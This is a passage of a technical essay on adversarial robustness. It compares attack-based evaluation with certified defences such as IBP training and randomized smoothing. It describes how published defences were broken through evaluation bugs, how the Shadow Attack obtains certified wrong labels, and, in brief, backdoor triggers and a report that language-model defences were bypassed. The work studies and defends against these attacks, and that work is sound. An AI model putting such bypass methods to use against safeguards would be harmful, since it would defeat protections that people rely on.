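All three are forms of gradient masking, in which the defence only disables the usual way of finding adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs: one large step works better than many small ones, an attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can, or an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change. Any of these means something is wrong with the attack.

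The two defences that survived were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Its gradients remain usable, so attacks succeed on many images, but no more often than Mądry and colleagues had said. The team had also run all the checks for hidden gradients. The other defence, by Na and colleagues, kept only 15% accuracy at about half that ε, compared with over 70% for Mądry and colleagues' method. Na and colleagues' defence survived mainly because they had tested it with a strong attack and claimed little for it.

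Athalye and colleagues left out one defence that claimed only black-box security and two defences that came with proofs, one of them by Raghunathan and colleagues. Their count is therefore not evidence of how certified defences would have fared.

### Defenders who attacked their own work

One response was to ask defenders to attack their own designs, and most soon did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences that came with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen recent defences they selected from three leading conferences. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, reports that all but three of the thirteen had already tried an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues call the problem "methodological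 rather than technical" because they needed no new techniques to circumvent the defences.

Some of the mistakes were simple. One adaptive attack was designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do that by raising every score equally, without changing the prediction. In another evaluation, the defenders' version of PGD left out the sign function, so its steps became tiny wherever the network was confident. Tramèr and colleagues' attack reduced that defence's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10.

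All thirteen defences failed, but this doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that illustrated different ideas. They did choose them before knowing how the attacks would turn out. Not every defence dropped to zero; the classifier in the first example fell from 55% to 37%.

Carlini gives three reasons for the weak evaluations. Attacking a defence properly is hard. Each conference received between fifty and a hundred defence papers, too many for the available experts to review. And researchers who have spent six months on a defence gain nothing by breaking it, because negative results are hard to publish.

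### One line of evaluation code

Four years later, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters each image before a network classifies it. Carlini (2024) pointed out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that some of the reported results were impossible. The Sabre paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can then do better than about 10% on ten digits.

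The explanation was a bug in the evaluation code, which wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, a technique for getting round hidden gradients. The filter already had a usable gradient, and BPDA replaced it with a much cruder estimate. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, removed the wrapper by changing one line. Accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%, and to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 7. On CIFAR-10 it also fell to 0%.

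Diallo and Patras acknowledged the result and added a step that rounded the pixel values. Their paper had not mentioned this step, but they told Carlini that it had always been part of the defence. They had written the rounding function to have a gradient, which pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini changed another line, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image against a model he had trained himself with their code. On MNIST, where the new step made every pixel fully black or fully white, the attack succeeded 21% of the time. Earlier researchers had reported 13% for that kind of rounding on its own, so adding Sabre seemed to make the model easier to attack.

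A third version rounded the pixels more coarsely, which made the gradient zero. Carlini turned the rounding off while searching for adversarial examples and back on to test them, and accuracy was 0%. The fourth version had no rounding. PGD raised its accuracy to 100%, so Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%.

Diallo and Patras replied that designing attacks specifically against Sabre was outside the scope of their paper. They accepted the argument about grey squares in theory, but wrote that it "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". That is true, and because attacks can miss perturbations that exist, accuracy under attack can't substitute for true robust accuracy.

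Language-model defences have done no better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*, with attack success rates above 90% for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### Whether better tests would be enough

These failures show that researchers often overestimated robustness by a wide margin because their attacks were weak. They don't show that proof is the only remedy, since adversarial training has held up without it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested 49 models with a stronger standard attack. For Mądry and colleagues' network, accuracy under attack fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. Carlini and colleagues proved, for a very small network, that adversarial training had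 made it harder to fool.

This larger survey is also less bleak than the earlier counts. Thirteen of the 49 models lost more than 10 percentage points. The survey used the same attack on every model, so some of the other 36 may lose more against an attack adapted to them.

Croce and Hein tried to make such testing routine with AutoAttack, which they recommended as a minimum test for any new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, which removes the need for tuning and the risk of doing it badly. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients, which helps when a defence hides them. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

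Passing a standard test such as AutoAttack can only be a minimum requirement for a defence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that they had broken completely. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a later example. The defence combines the network's readings of an image at several resolutions, with random noise added. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under AutoAttack but 11% under an attack adapted to the defence.

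Another approach is to test the attack before trusting its failure. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, keep the defended network but replace its last layer. They pick random points well inside the perturbation set and others on its edge, and train the new layer to tell the two groups apart. If it separates them perfectly, the points on the edge get a different answer from the original image, so the modified network certainly has adversarial examples. If an attack finds none, its failure on the defended network is only weak evidence of robustness.

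The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. The test could also have given early warning about the defence that Zhang and colleagues examined, since the original attack found the planted examples only 60% of the time. But passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because an attack might find the planted examples and still miss those in the original network.

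Attackers make mistakes too. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues ran an attack in stages and measured the permitted change from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, who co-developed the defence, found the bug. This kind of error is easy to check for by measuring how far the supposed adversarial example is from the original. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished examples and check them with a separate program.

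Better testing therefore makes the estimates more believable, though each new defence requires expert work, some of which AI agents can now do. But testing can't establish a lower limit on true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' 44.04% on CIFAR-10, for example, has no proven lower limit. By contrast, the model that best resisted AutoAttack on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was trained to be provably robust. Its reported accuracy under attack was 96.38%, which AutoAttack lowered to 93.96%, but it also had a certified accuracy of 93.32%. If the verifier is sound, future attacks can lower the model's accuracy by at most another 0.64 points in total.

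On harder images, however, the accuracy that could be proved was low. Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was allowed large changes, and Zimmermann and colleagues still found certified defences behind in 2022. Anyone who insisted on a proof in those years had to accept lower accuracy under attack in return for knowing that it would not fall.

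## How known attacks decide what a proof covers

A certificate covers only the input changes in its perturbation set. Two models with equally sound certificates can therefore give very different protection, depending on which changes people chose to include. The scope claim is that people need to know about attacks to make that choice well. If so, proofs against each kind of change should have appeared only after an attack used it, and mostly they did.

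### Attacks and certificates by date

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny pixel changes could fool deep networks. Hein and Andriushchenko were among the first to prove how large such a change must be before an image classifier's answer can change. Other attacks alter the input in different ways, or alter the training data, so each needs a perturbation set of its own:

- Patches: the attacker changes one small region of the image as much as they like. Brown and colleagues made a printable sticker that led classifiers to label whatever was next to it as a toaster. Chiang and colleagues broke existing defences against patches and then presented a certified one.
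- Rotations and shifts: Engstrom and colleagues fooled classifiers by turning and moving pictures slightly. Pei and colleagues verified networks against such changes by listing the distinct images that a change could produce and checking each one. Balunović and colleagues later computed bounds for a whole range of angles at once.
- Word substitutions: Alzantot and colleagues replaced words with near-synonyms until a text classifier changed its answer. Jia and colleagues used IBP to prove, for some texts, that no combination of allowed substitutes would do so.
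- Training-data poisoning: Biggio and colleagues damaged a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, by adding a few chosen examples to its training data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang computed an approximate upper limit on such damage for models that first remove outliers from their data.
- Backdoors: Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data so that a network worked normally until a trigger appeared, such as a small sticker on a stop sign. Wang and colleagues obtained certificates, though weak ones, by adding random noise to the training data as well as to the input.

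| Attack | Prominent early attack | Early certificate | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017 | 3½ years |
| Patches | Brown and colleagues, 2017 | Chiang and colleagues, 2020 | 2 years |
| Rotations and shifts | Engstrom and colleagues, 2017 | Pei and colleagues, 2017 | none |
| Word substitutions | Alzantot and colleagues, 2018 | Jia and colleagues, 2019 | 1½ years |
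| Training-data poisoning | Biggio and colleagues, 2012 | Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017 | 5 years |
| Backdoors | Gu and colleagues, 2017 | Wang and colleagues, 2020 | 2½ years |

The attack came first in five of the six rows, but the gaps are only a rough guide because it is hard to establish who was first in each row. In at least one case, the attack also determined what the proof covered, since Jia and colleagues based their list of allowed substitutes on the one Alzantot and colleagues had used.

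Rotations are the exception. Both papers appeared in December 2017, and people sometimes hold a camera at an angle, so researchers could think of rotations without first seeing an attack. The row on poisoning also omits proofs that came decades before Biggio and colleagues' attack. In the 1980s, Valiant, and then Kearns and Li, proved results about how large a share of the training examples an adversary can choose before learning fails.

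The table is also biased towards attacks. Each row is a kind of attack, so a property proved without any attack in mind would not have a row.

### A robot arm in 2010

The clearest example of such a property is from 2010, three years before Szegedy and colleagues' paper. Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden neurons to predict where the end of an industrial robot arm would be, along one axis, from the angles of its six joints. All 141 training examples came from the region where the arm could move safely, between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. The network should therefore never predict a position outside that region. For given limits l and h, the property to prove was

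l ≤ ν(x) ≤ h for every allowed input x

where ν(x) is the network's prediction.

Each hidden neuron applied the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 1/4. Over an interval of width p, the curve rises by at most p/4, so Pulina and Tacchella could enclose it in boxes p wide and p/4 tall. A solver then looked for an input that could take the boxed version of the network outside the limits. If there was none, the real network was safe too, because its curve lies inside the boxes. If the solver found one, the program tried it on the real network. If that network stayed within the limits, the alarm was false, and the program narrowed the boxes and searched again.

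The network seemed accurate, with a typical error of 2.4 centimetres on examples held out of training, but the program found inputs for which the network predicted positions outside the intended range of ±0.35 metres, some of them outside ±0.55. The narrowest range the program could prove was ±0.575 metres, 64% wider than intended. Pulina and Tacchella then added two of the solver's false alarms to the training data, with correct answers from a simulator, and retrained the network after adding each one. This narrowed the proven range to ±0.355 metres. When they used a random example in place of the second false alarm, the best of ten networks reached only ±0.4.

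Pulina and Tacchella cite 18 works, none of them about attacks on machine learning. They took their limits from the region where the arm could move safely. Like Katz and colleagues' work on aircraft networks, this counts against the strict version of the scope claim. But Pulina and Tacchella's property was unusually easy to write down because it consisted of two limits on a single number. Nobody can specify in the same way which images show a stop sign, so people who verify image classifiers have had to use another guide, often an attack.

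### Certified and wrong

Attackers can also take advantage of whatever a certificate leaves out. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, presented the Shadow Attack, which changes an image by more than the certificate covers but in a way that people hardly notice. PGD keeps the change δ within a fixed size. The Shadow Attack has no such limit and instead maximises

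loss − λ₁ · C(δ) − λ₂ · TV(δ) − λ₃ · Dissim(δ)

The three penalties, weighted by the λs, keep the image looking natural. C limits the average change to each colour, TV penalises differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, and Dissim penalises changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The resulting changes mostly lighten and darken parts of the picture smoothly, which can add up to a large change.

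The attack is also designed to produce a strong certificate for the wrong label. One of its targets was randomized smoothing, a certified defence that classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. The defence certifies a larger radius when a larger share of the copies get that label, so the attack searches for an image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label. In one example, the smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and certified the answer.

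The small network with margin 1 − |x| shows why this does not contradict any theorem. It outputs A when |x| is below 1 and B when |x| is above 1. Suppose the original input is x = 0 and a person would still call x = 3 an A.

1. At x = 0 and ε = 0.6, the network has a valid certificate for A, which covers every input from −0.6 to 0.6.
2. The attacker submits 3, which is outside that range, and the network answers B.
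3. The verifier never sees the original input. It receives 3 and checks every input from 2.4 to 3.6. The score of B is at least 2.4 on that range and the score of A is always 1, so the verifier issues a certificate for B.
4. Both certificates are true. They could conflict only if some input belonged to both ranges, and none does.
5. The user sees the answer B with a valid certificate. If they take this to mean that the input is genuine or the answer correct, the attacker has succeeded.

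The altered input even looks safer than the original, since the network is robust up to a distance of 2 around x = 3 but only up to 1 around x = 0. Ghiasi and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. They measured radii by straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm), the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. With moderate noise, the average certified radius was 0.47 for natural images and 0.65 for altered ones. They write that this held in general, but on ImageNet it held only at the lowest noise level, where altered images averaged 0.31 and natural ones 0.30. At the highest noise level, altered images averaged 0.64 and natural ones 1.04. To save computation, they tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

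The attack also worked on networks that use interval bounds rather than random sampling. Ghiasi and colleagues tested eight large CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method related to IBP, at ε = 8/255. On average, about 33% of altered images received a wrong label and a certificate, more than the roughly 29% of natural images that received the right label and a certificate.

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that needs much smaller changes than the Shadow Attack. It alters only the regions of an image that matter most to the classifier, and its changes follow the outlines of objects. In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack changed it by a distance of 13.28 and obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label, while the new attack changed it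 by 4 and obtained 1.23. A distance of 4 still exceeds both the original radius and the new one, as it must if both certificates are valid. In a small online study, people judged the new attack's images more natural than the Shadow Attack's between 58% and 74% of the time, depending on the size of the change. The study did not test whether they could tell the altered images from the originals.

### Whether attackers make small changes

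These results make certificates for small pixel changes look less useful, and some researchers had already doubted that such changes were the right ones to study. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed papers on defences and found that well over fifty used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, but did not find a convincing example.

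Real attackers have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that looks for copyrighted video, but can crop the picture or film it off a television screen because viewers don't mind. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition system anything. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

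The size of a pixel change is also a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone can tell when a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images this is a large change by the usual measures. In an image of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift changes every pixel by the full range, so a certificate for ε = 8/255 does not cover it.

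This complicates the scope claim, because a known attack can lead people to the wrong perturbation set. More realistic attacks were already known. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes Lowd and Meek's "good word attack", in which a spammer gets a message past a filter by adding words that are common in legitimate mail. That attack dates from 2005, eight years before Szegedy and colleagues' paper, but much of the research on certificates followed the later and more surprising result about images. Knowing about attacks helps people choose a perturbation set only if they also ask which attacks someone would want to use.

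### The case for certifying small changes anyway

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certifying robustness to small changes, as measured by ℓp distances such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They accept that the usual threat model is too weak, since real attackers need not keep their changes small, and also too strong, since it lets the attacker set every pixel exactly. They also accept that few companies use certified defences. But they regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for a model whose security matters.

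This reasoning holds when the attacker can make small changes as well as large ones. A model that withstands every change in a large set also withstands every change in a smaller set inside it, so robustness to small changes is necessary for robustness to the larger set, though far from sufficient. But Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that does better against tiny perturbations but worse on ordinary signs, especially since a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

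Mangal and colleagues also argue that the methods carry over to other kinds of change. The rotated versions of an image do not form an ℓp ball, but a single number, the angle, describes each of them. A perturbation set for rotations can therefore be

S(x) = all images made by rotating x by an angle θ with |θ| ≤ 10°

and the verifier works with a range of angles in place of a range of pixel values. This supports the idea that research on small changes was a useful first step, even if few attackers make them.

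Their most important argument is that nobody can formally define the set people really want to cover, which is every image that means the same as the original. One could train a second network to judge whether two images mean the same, but an attacker could fool that network too, making the certificate worthless. The problem is even harder for language models, because the output people want to rule out is also difficult to define. On this view, small pixel changes are worth certifying partly because they can be defined exactly.

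*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows how little of the input space such sets cover. An MNIST test image can be further from the nearest training image than an adversarial example is. Certifying the neighbourhood of every training image would therefore still cover none of the test images. Geng and colleagues instead define regions by which neurons are active. They find neurons that are nearly always on, or nearly always off, for a given digit, and prove that every input with that pattern gets that digit's label. Verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images.

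This gives a much larger set without using attacks to choose it, but it has a similar weakness to the second network that Mangal and colleagues reject. It proves what label the network gives to inputs with a certain pattern, but not that those inputs show the digit. The loosest pattern for zero matched 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set and 20 images of other digits. A stricter pattern matched 775 zeros and only one other image.

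### What a user can conclude from a certificate

Mangal and colleagues also prove that if a system answers only when it can certify the input it received at radius ε, none of its answers is the result of a successful attack. This follows from the symmetry behind Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack. If the altered input is within ε of the original, the original is also within ε of the altered input, so the certificate covers both and they get the same answer. The result seems to contradict the Shadow Attack.

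In the small network with ε = 1.2, an attacker can move the input from 0 to 1.1 and get the answer B. But the range to certify then runs from −0.1 to 2.3, which includes inputs that get the answer A, so the verifier issues no certificate and the system gives no answer. The attacker who moved the input from 0 to 3 got a certified wrong answer only by moving it more than 1.2. The Shadow Attack also moves inputs by more than ε, so the theorem, which assumes that the attacker stays within ε, doesn't cover it.

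Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, do not start from that assumption. Their first theorem is that the existence of a certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with the input. A clean image with the right label and an altered image with the wrong one can both have certificates. They give the example of a useless classifier that always returns the same class with the same confidence and can certify every input.

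The two theorems are compatible, since Cullen and colleagues agree that the answer does not change if the attacker stays within the certified distance. In that case, the user learns that any alteration did not change the answer, but not whether anyone altered the input.

Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. That seems too strong, since a missing certificate may only mean that the verifier's bounds were loose, as with IBP on the small network at ε = 0.6. Mangal and colleagues note that a failed check guarantees nothing, and that attackers can deliberately cause failures to make a system less useful.

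A second theorem concerns certificates that measure distance differently from the attacker. If an image has d pixel values and a certificate covers changes up to an ℓ2 distance of r, the largest change to every pixel that it is sure to cover is

r / √d

An ImageNet picture of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. A certified radius of 1 is close to the average for natural images in Ghiasi and colleagues' noisiest test. If every value changes by the same amount, that radius guarantees protection only for changes of up to 1/388 of the full range, about two thirds of one step on the 255-step brightness scale. Larger changes to every value may still be harmless, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

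Cullen and colleagues worry that certificates will turn into "security theater", because people who hear that a model has a guarantee may drop other protections. They grant that partial protection is better than none, but think the word "guarantee" will mislead users who don't know its limits. This is a plausible prediction, but they present no evidence about how users behave. They also argue that certificates can help attackers decide where to search.

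These criticisms matter much less for certified accuracy on a test set, where the testers know the right labels and start from unaltered images. In a deployed system, somebody has to ensure by other means that attackers stay inside the perturbation set, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a product whose attackers would have to stay inside it.

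## Certified defences built with attacks and without them

Ordinary training rarely produces a model that a verifier can certify for a chosen perturbation set. The construction claim is that attacks are a component of the methods that do. Two well-known methods train certifiable models without running an attack, so the claim is false if it means that attacks are always necessary. Attacks may still make certified models better, and how much they help depends heavily on how large a change the threat model allows.

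### Training on interval bounds alone

Gowal and colleagues trained networks on IBP's limits instead of on adversarial examples. For each training image, they passed the whole perturbation set through the network as intervals. They then gave the correct class the lowest score in its interval and every other class the highest, and computed the usual loss on these scores. Perhaps no single input produces this combination, but no allowed input can do worse. The full training loss was

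κ · (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

Training began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and moved slowly to κ = 1/2 and the full ε. Gowal and colleagues found that the method worked only if ε rose slowly.

Training on IBP's limits works, even though they can be very loose, because training changes the network until the limits are tight. Suppose that training can multiply the score of B by a weight w in the small network with margin 1 − |x|. The true minimum margin is then 1 − wε, and IBP's lower limit is 1 − 2wε. At ε = 0.6 and w = 1, the limit is −0.2, so IBP gives no certificate. Halving w raises the limit to 0.4 and halves the gap between the limit and the true minimum. But the network now classifies an input as B only when |x| is above 2, instead of above 1. If an input such as 1.5 really is a B, the network has become certifiable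 but now gets that input wrong.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy for a single model from 21.78% to 32.04%. They also certified 6.13% of images from a reduced version of ImageNet at ε = 1/255, which is low but above the 0.1% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer.

Researchers have since tried training on bounds tighter than interval bounds, but the results were usually worse. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the loss, which is smoother and more continuous with interval bounds and therefore easier to minimise.

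### Randomized smoothing

IBP has to follow the computation through every layer, and in 2019 no method of that kind could certify a network large enough for full-size ImageNet pictures. Randomized smoothing could, because it treats the network as a black box. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f most often gives to copies of the input x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.

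Let A be the most common label and p_A the probability that f gives it to a noisy copy. Let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g answers A at every point within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

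The proof considers the worst classifier that fits these numbers. With two classes, we know only that f labels 90% of the noisy copies of x as A. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud of copies with it. Of all the classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud as A, the one that labels the fewest of the moved copies as A has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In a Gaussian cloud, a flat boundary with 90% of the copies on one side lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which is a distance of 0.64 here. If the centre moves by less than that, it stays on A's side of the boundary, so more than half of the copies still get the label A, and so does the input. Any other classifier with the same 90% labels at least as many of the moved copies as A.

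This argument does not depend on how f works or how an attacker would search. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight, so nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier proved a weaker guarantee, using inequalities from differential privacy.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the verifier estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower limit. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, and large radii require many samples. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 100 noisy copies all get the label A. At 99.9% confidence, the verifier can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 100,000 copies all got the label A, the radius would be about 1.9.

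The classifier also has to classify noisy images correctly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. On ImageNet, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. For a radius of 3, the best noise level was four times as high, and certified accuracy fell to 12% and accuracy on unaltered images to 44%.

Neither randomized smoothing nor interval bound propagation (IBP) training needs an attack at any stage, so it is possible to build a provably robust model without one. The two methods' accuracies aren't comparable, because smoothing certifies ℓ2 distances and IBP usually certifies a limit on the change to each pixel.

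### Attacking the smoothed classifier

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues provided a clean test of what an attack can add. They kept Cohen and colleagues' certificate, network designs and noise, and changed only how they trained f.

Their idea was to train on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier g, although f is the network that learns. For this they needed an attack on g, and an earlier attempt by Cohen and colleagues had not been effective. That attempt looked for an altered image whose noisy copies had a high average loss. Salman and colleagues first averaged the probability of the correct class over the copies, as a smoothed classifier would, and only then computed the loss:

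−log( average over the noisy copies of the probability of the correct class )

The order matters because the loss for a single copy can be very large. Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.4 on both noisy copies of altered image U, and 0.99 and 0.001 on two noisy copies of altered image V. The average loss is 0.92 for U and 3.46 for V, so the older attack selects V. But U does more damage to the smoothed classifier, because the average probability of the correct class is 0.4 for U and about 0.5 for V.

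During training, Salman and colleagues estimated the average from at most eight noisy copies of each image, used PGD to attack that estimate, and then trained f on noisy copies of the attacked image. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. At a radius of 2.25 on CIFAR-10, it rose from 4% to 16%.

Ordinary adversarial training of f gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than training with an attack suited to the defence. This is good evidence for the practical form of the construction claim. The attack plays no part in the proof, as Salman and colleagues point out. If it had missed every adversarial example, the certificates would still have been valid, though fewer or smaller.

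### Between a lower and an upper bound

For certificates based on interval bound propagation (IBP), attacks are used directly in the training loss. The true worst-case loss lies between the loss at an attacked point, which is a lower bound, and the upper bound that IBP computes. Training only on the lower bound, as adversarial training does, produces networks that do well under attack but that verifiers can hardly certify. Training only on the upper bound, as IBP training does, produces networks that are easy to certify but less accurate on unaltered images.

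At ε = 0.6, the small network's true minimum margin is 0.4, which PGD finds when it starts away from zero. IBP's lower bound is −0.2. The usual two-class loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.51 for PGD's margin and 0.80 for IBP's. The network looks robust to a trainer who uses only the PGD loss, so the trainer has little reason to make it easier to certify. Using only the IBP loss means treating the network as if it were vulnerable, which may sacrifice accuracy to correct a fault it does not have.

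In 2024, De Palma, Bunel and four co-authors proposed losses that can be set anywhere between these two ends. MTL-IBP averages the two losses, with a weight α on IBP:

(1 − α) · (loss at the attacked point) + α · (loss from IBP's limits)

With α = 1/2, the loss in the example is 0.66. CC-IBP, a similar method, averages the margins before computing the loss. The average of 0.4 and −0.2 is 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.64.

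SABR, which Müller and colleagues had proposed a year earlier, finds a value between the bounds in another way. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that it computes interval bounds only for a small box around an attacked point, moved if necessary to stay inside the perturbation set. In the example, the attack ends at x = 0.6, so a box with a third of the full radius, or 0.2, runs from 0.2 to 0.6. Over that range −x is always negative, so the second ReLU is zero and the error that made IBP too pessimistic disappears. The lower limit on the margin is 0.4, which is exact.

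But SABR depends on the attack. At ε = 1.2, PGD that starts at x = 0 stays there, and the box runs from −0.4 to 0.4. IBP's lower bound for that box is 0.2, but the true minimum over the whole perturbation set is −0.2. The training loss would therefore treat a vulnerable network as robust. The same error can occur with mixed losses when α is below 1. Certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the full perturbation set after training, without relying on the attack.

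The combination may work partly because training on strong attacks already makes networks somewhat easier to bound. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found that adversarially trained networks had lower IBP loss when the training attack took more steps. Training on attacks with several steps makes networks closer to linear around each image, and interval bounds are tighter there.

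The weight on IBP can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.05% and 5% in a related loss on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes. As they lowered the weight, accuracy rose both on unaltered images and under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then collapsed.

### How much the attacks add

Training methods are hard to compare fairly because each has many settings, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than older ones. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave each method the same automated search of 300 trials per benchmark. They list two of the resulting networks for each method on each CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet benchmark. The table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy, written as accuracy on unaltered images / certified accuracy.

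| Method | Attacks in training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | no | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | no | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | yes | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | yes | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

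Methods that use attacks do clearly better against small changes to the input. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.6 percentage points higher than IBP's on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 9.1 points higher on TinyImageNet. CROWN-IBP, which uses no attacks but adds a tighter kind of bound at the network's output during part of the training, achieves more than half of the gain on CIFAR-10 but almost none of it on TinyImageNet.

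At ε = 8/255, attacks add nothing to certified accuracy, though they raise accuracy on unaltered images by a few points. They don't improve certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 either, where IBP alone certified 94.00% and MTL-IBP, which uses attacks, certified 93.73%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large ε has stalled since IBP training was introduced, and that earlier papers overstated the gains because they had tuned IBP poorly.

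SortNet has the highest certified accuracy (40.39%) on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison. Its design ensures that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. Changing each pixel by up to ε can lower the margin between the correct class and any other by at most 2ε, so any correctly classified image with a margin above 2ε is certified without an attack. SortNet does much worse relative to other methods at ε = 2/255, where it certifies 56.94%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have some fundamental limitation at large ε, which would explain why better training losses have not helped, but nobody has shown this for the networks in these experiments.

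All these figures are probably somewhat too high as predictions for new images, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test set. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse. The certificates for the test images are still valid.

### Learning from a teacher trained on attacks

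Like defensive distillation, two methods from 2026 train a student network to imitate a teacher, but they get their guarantee from interval bounds and use the teacher to recover some of the accuracy lost by training with those bounds. In both methods, the teacher is a network of the same design trained with ordinary adversarial training.

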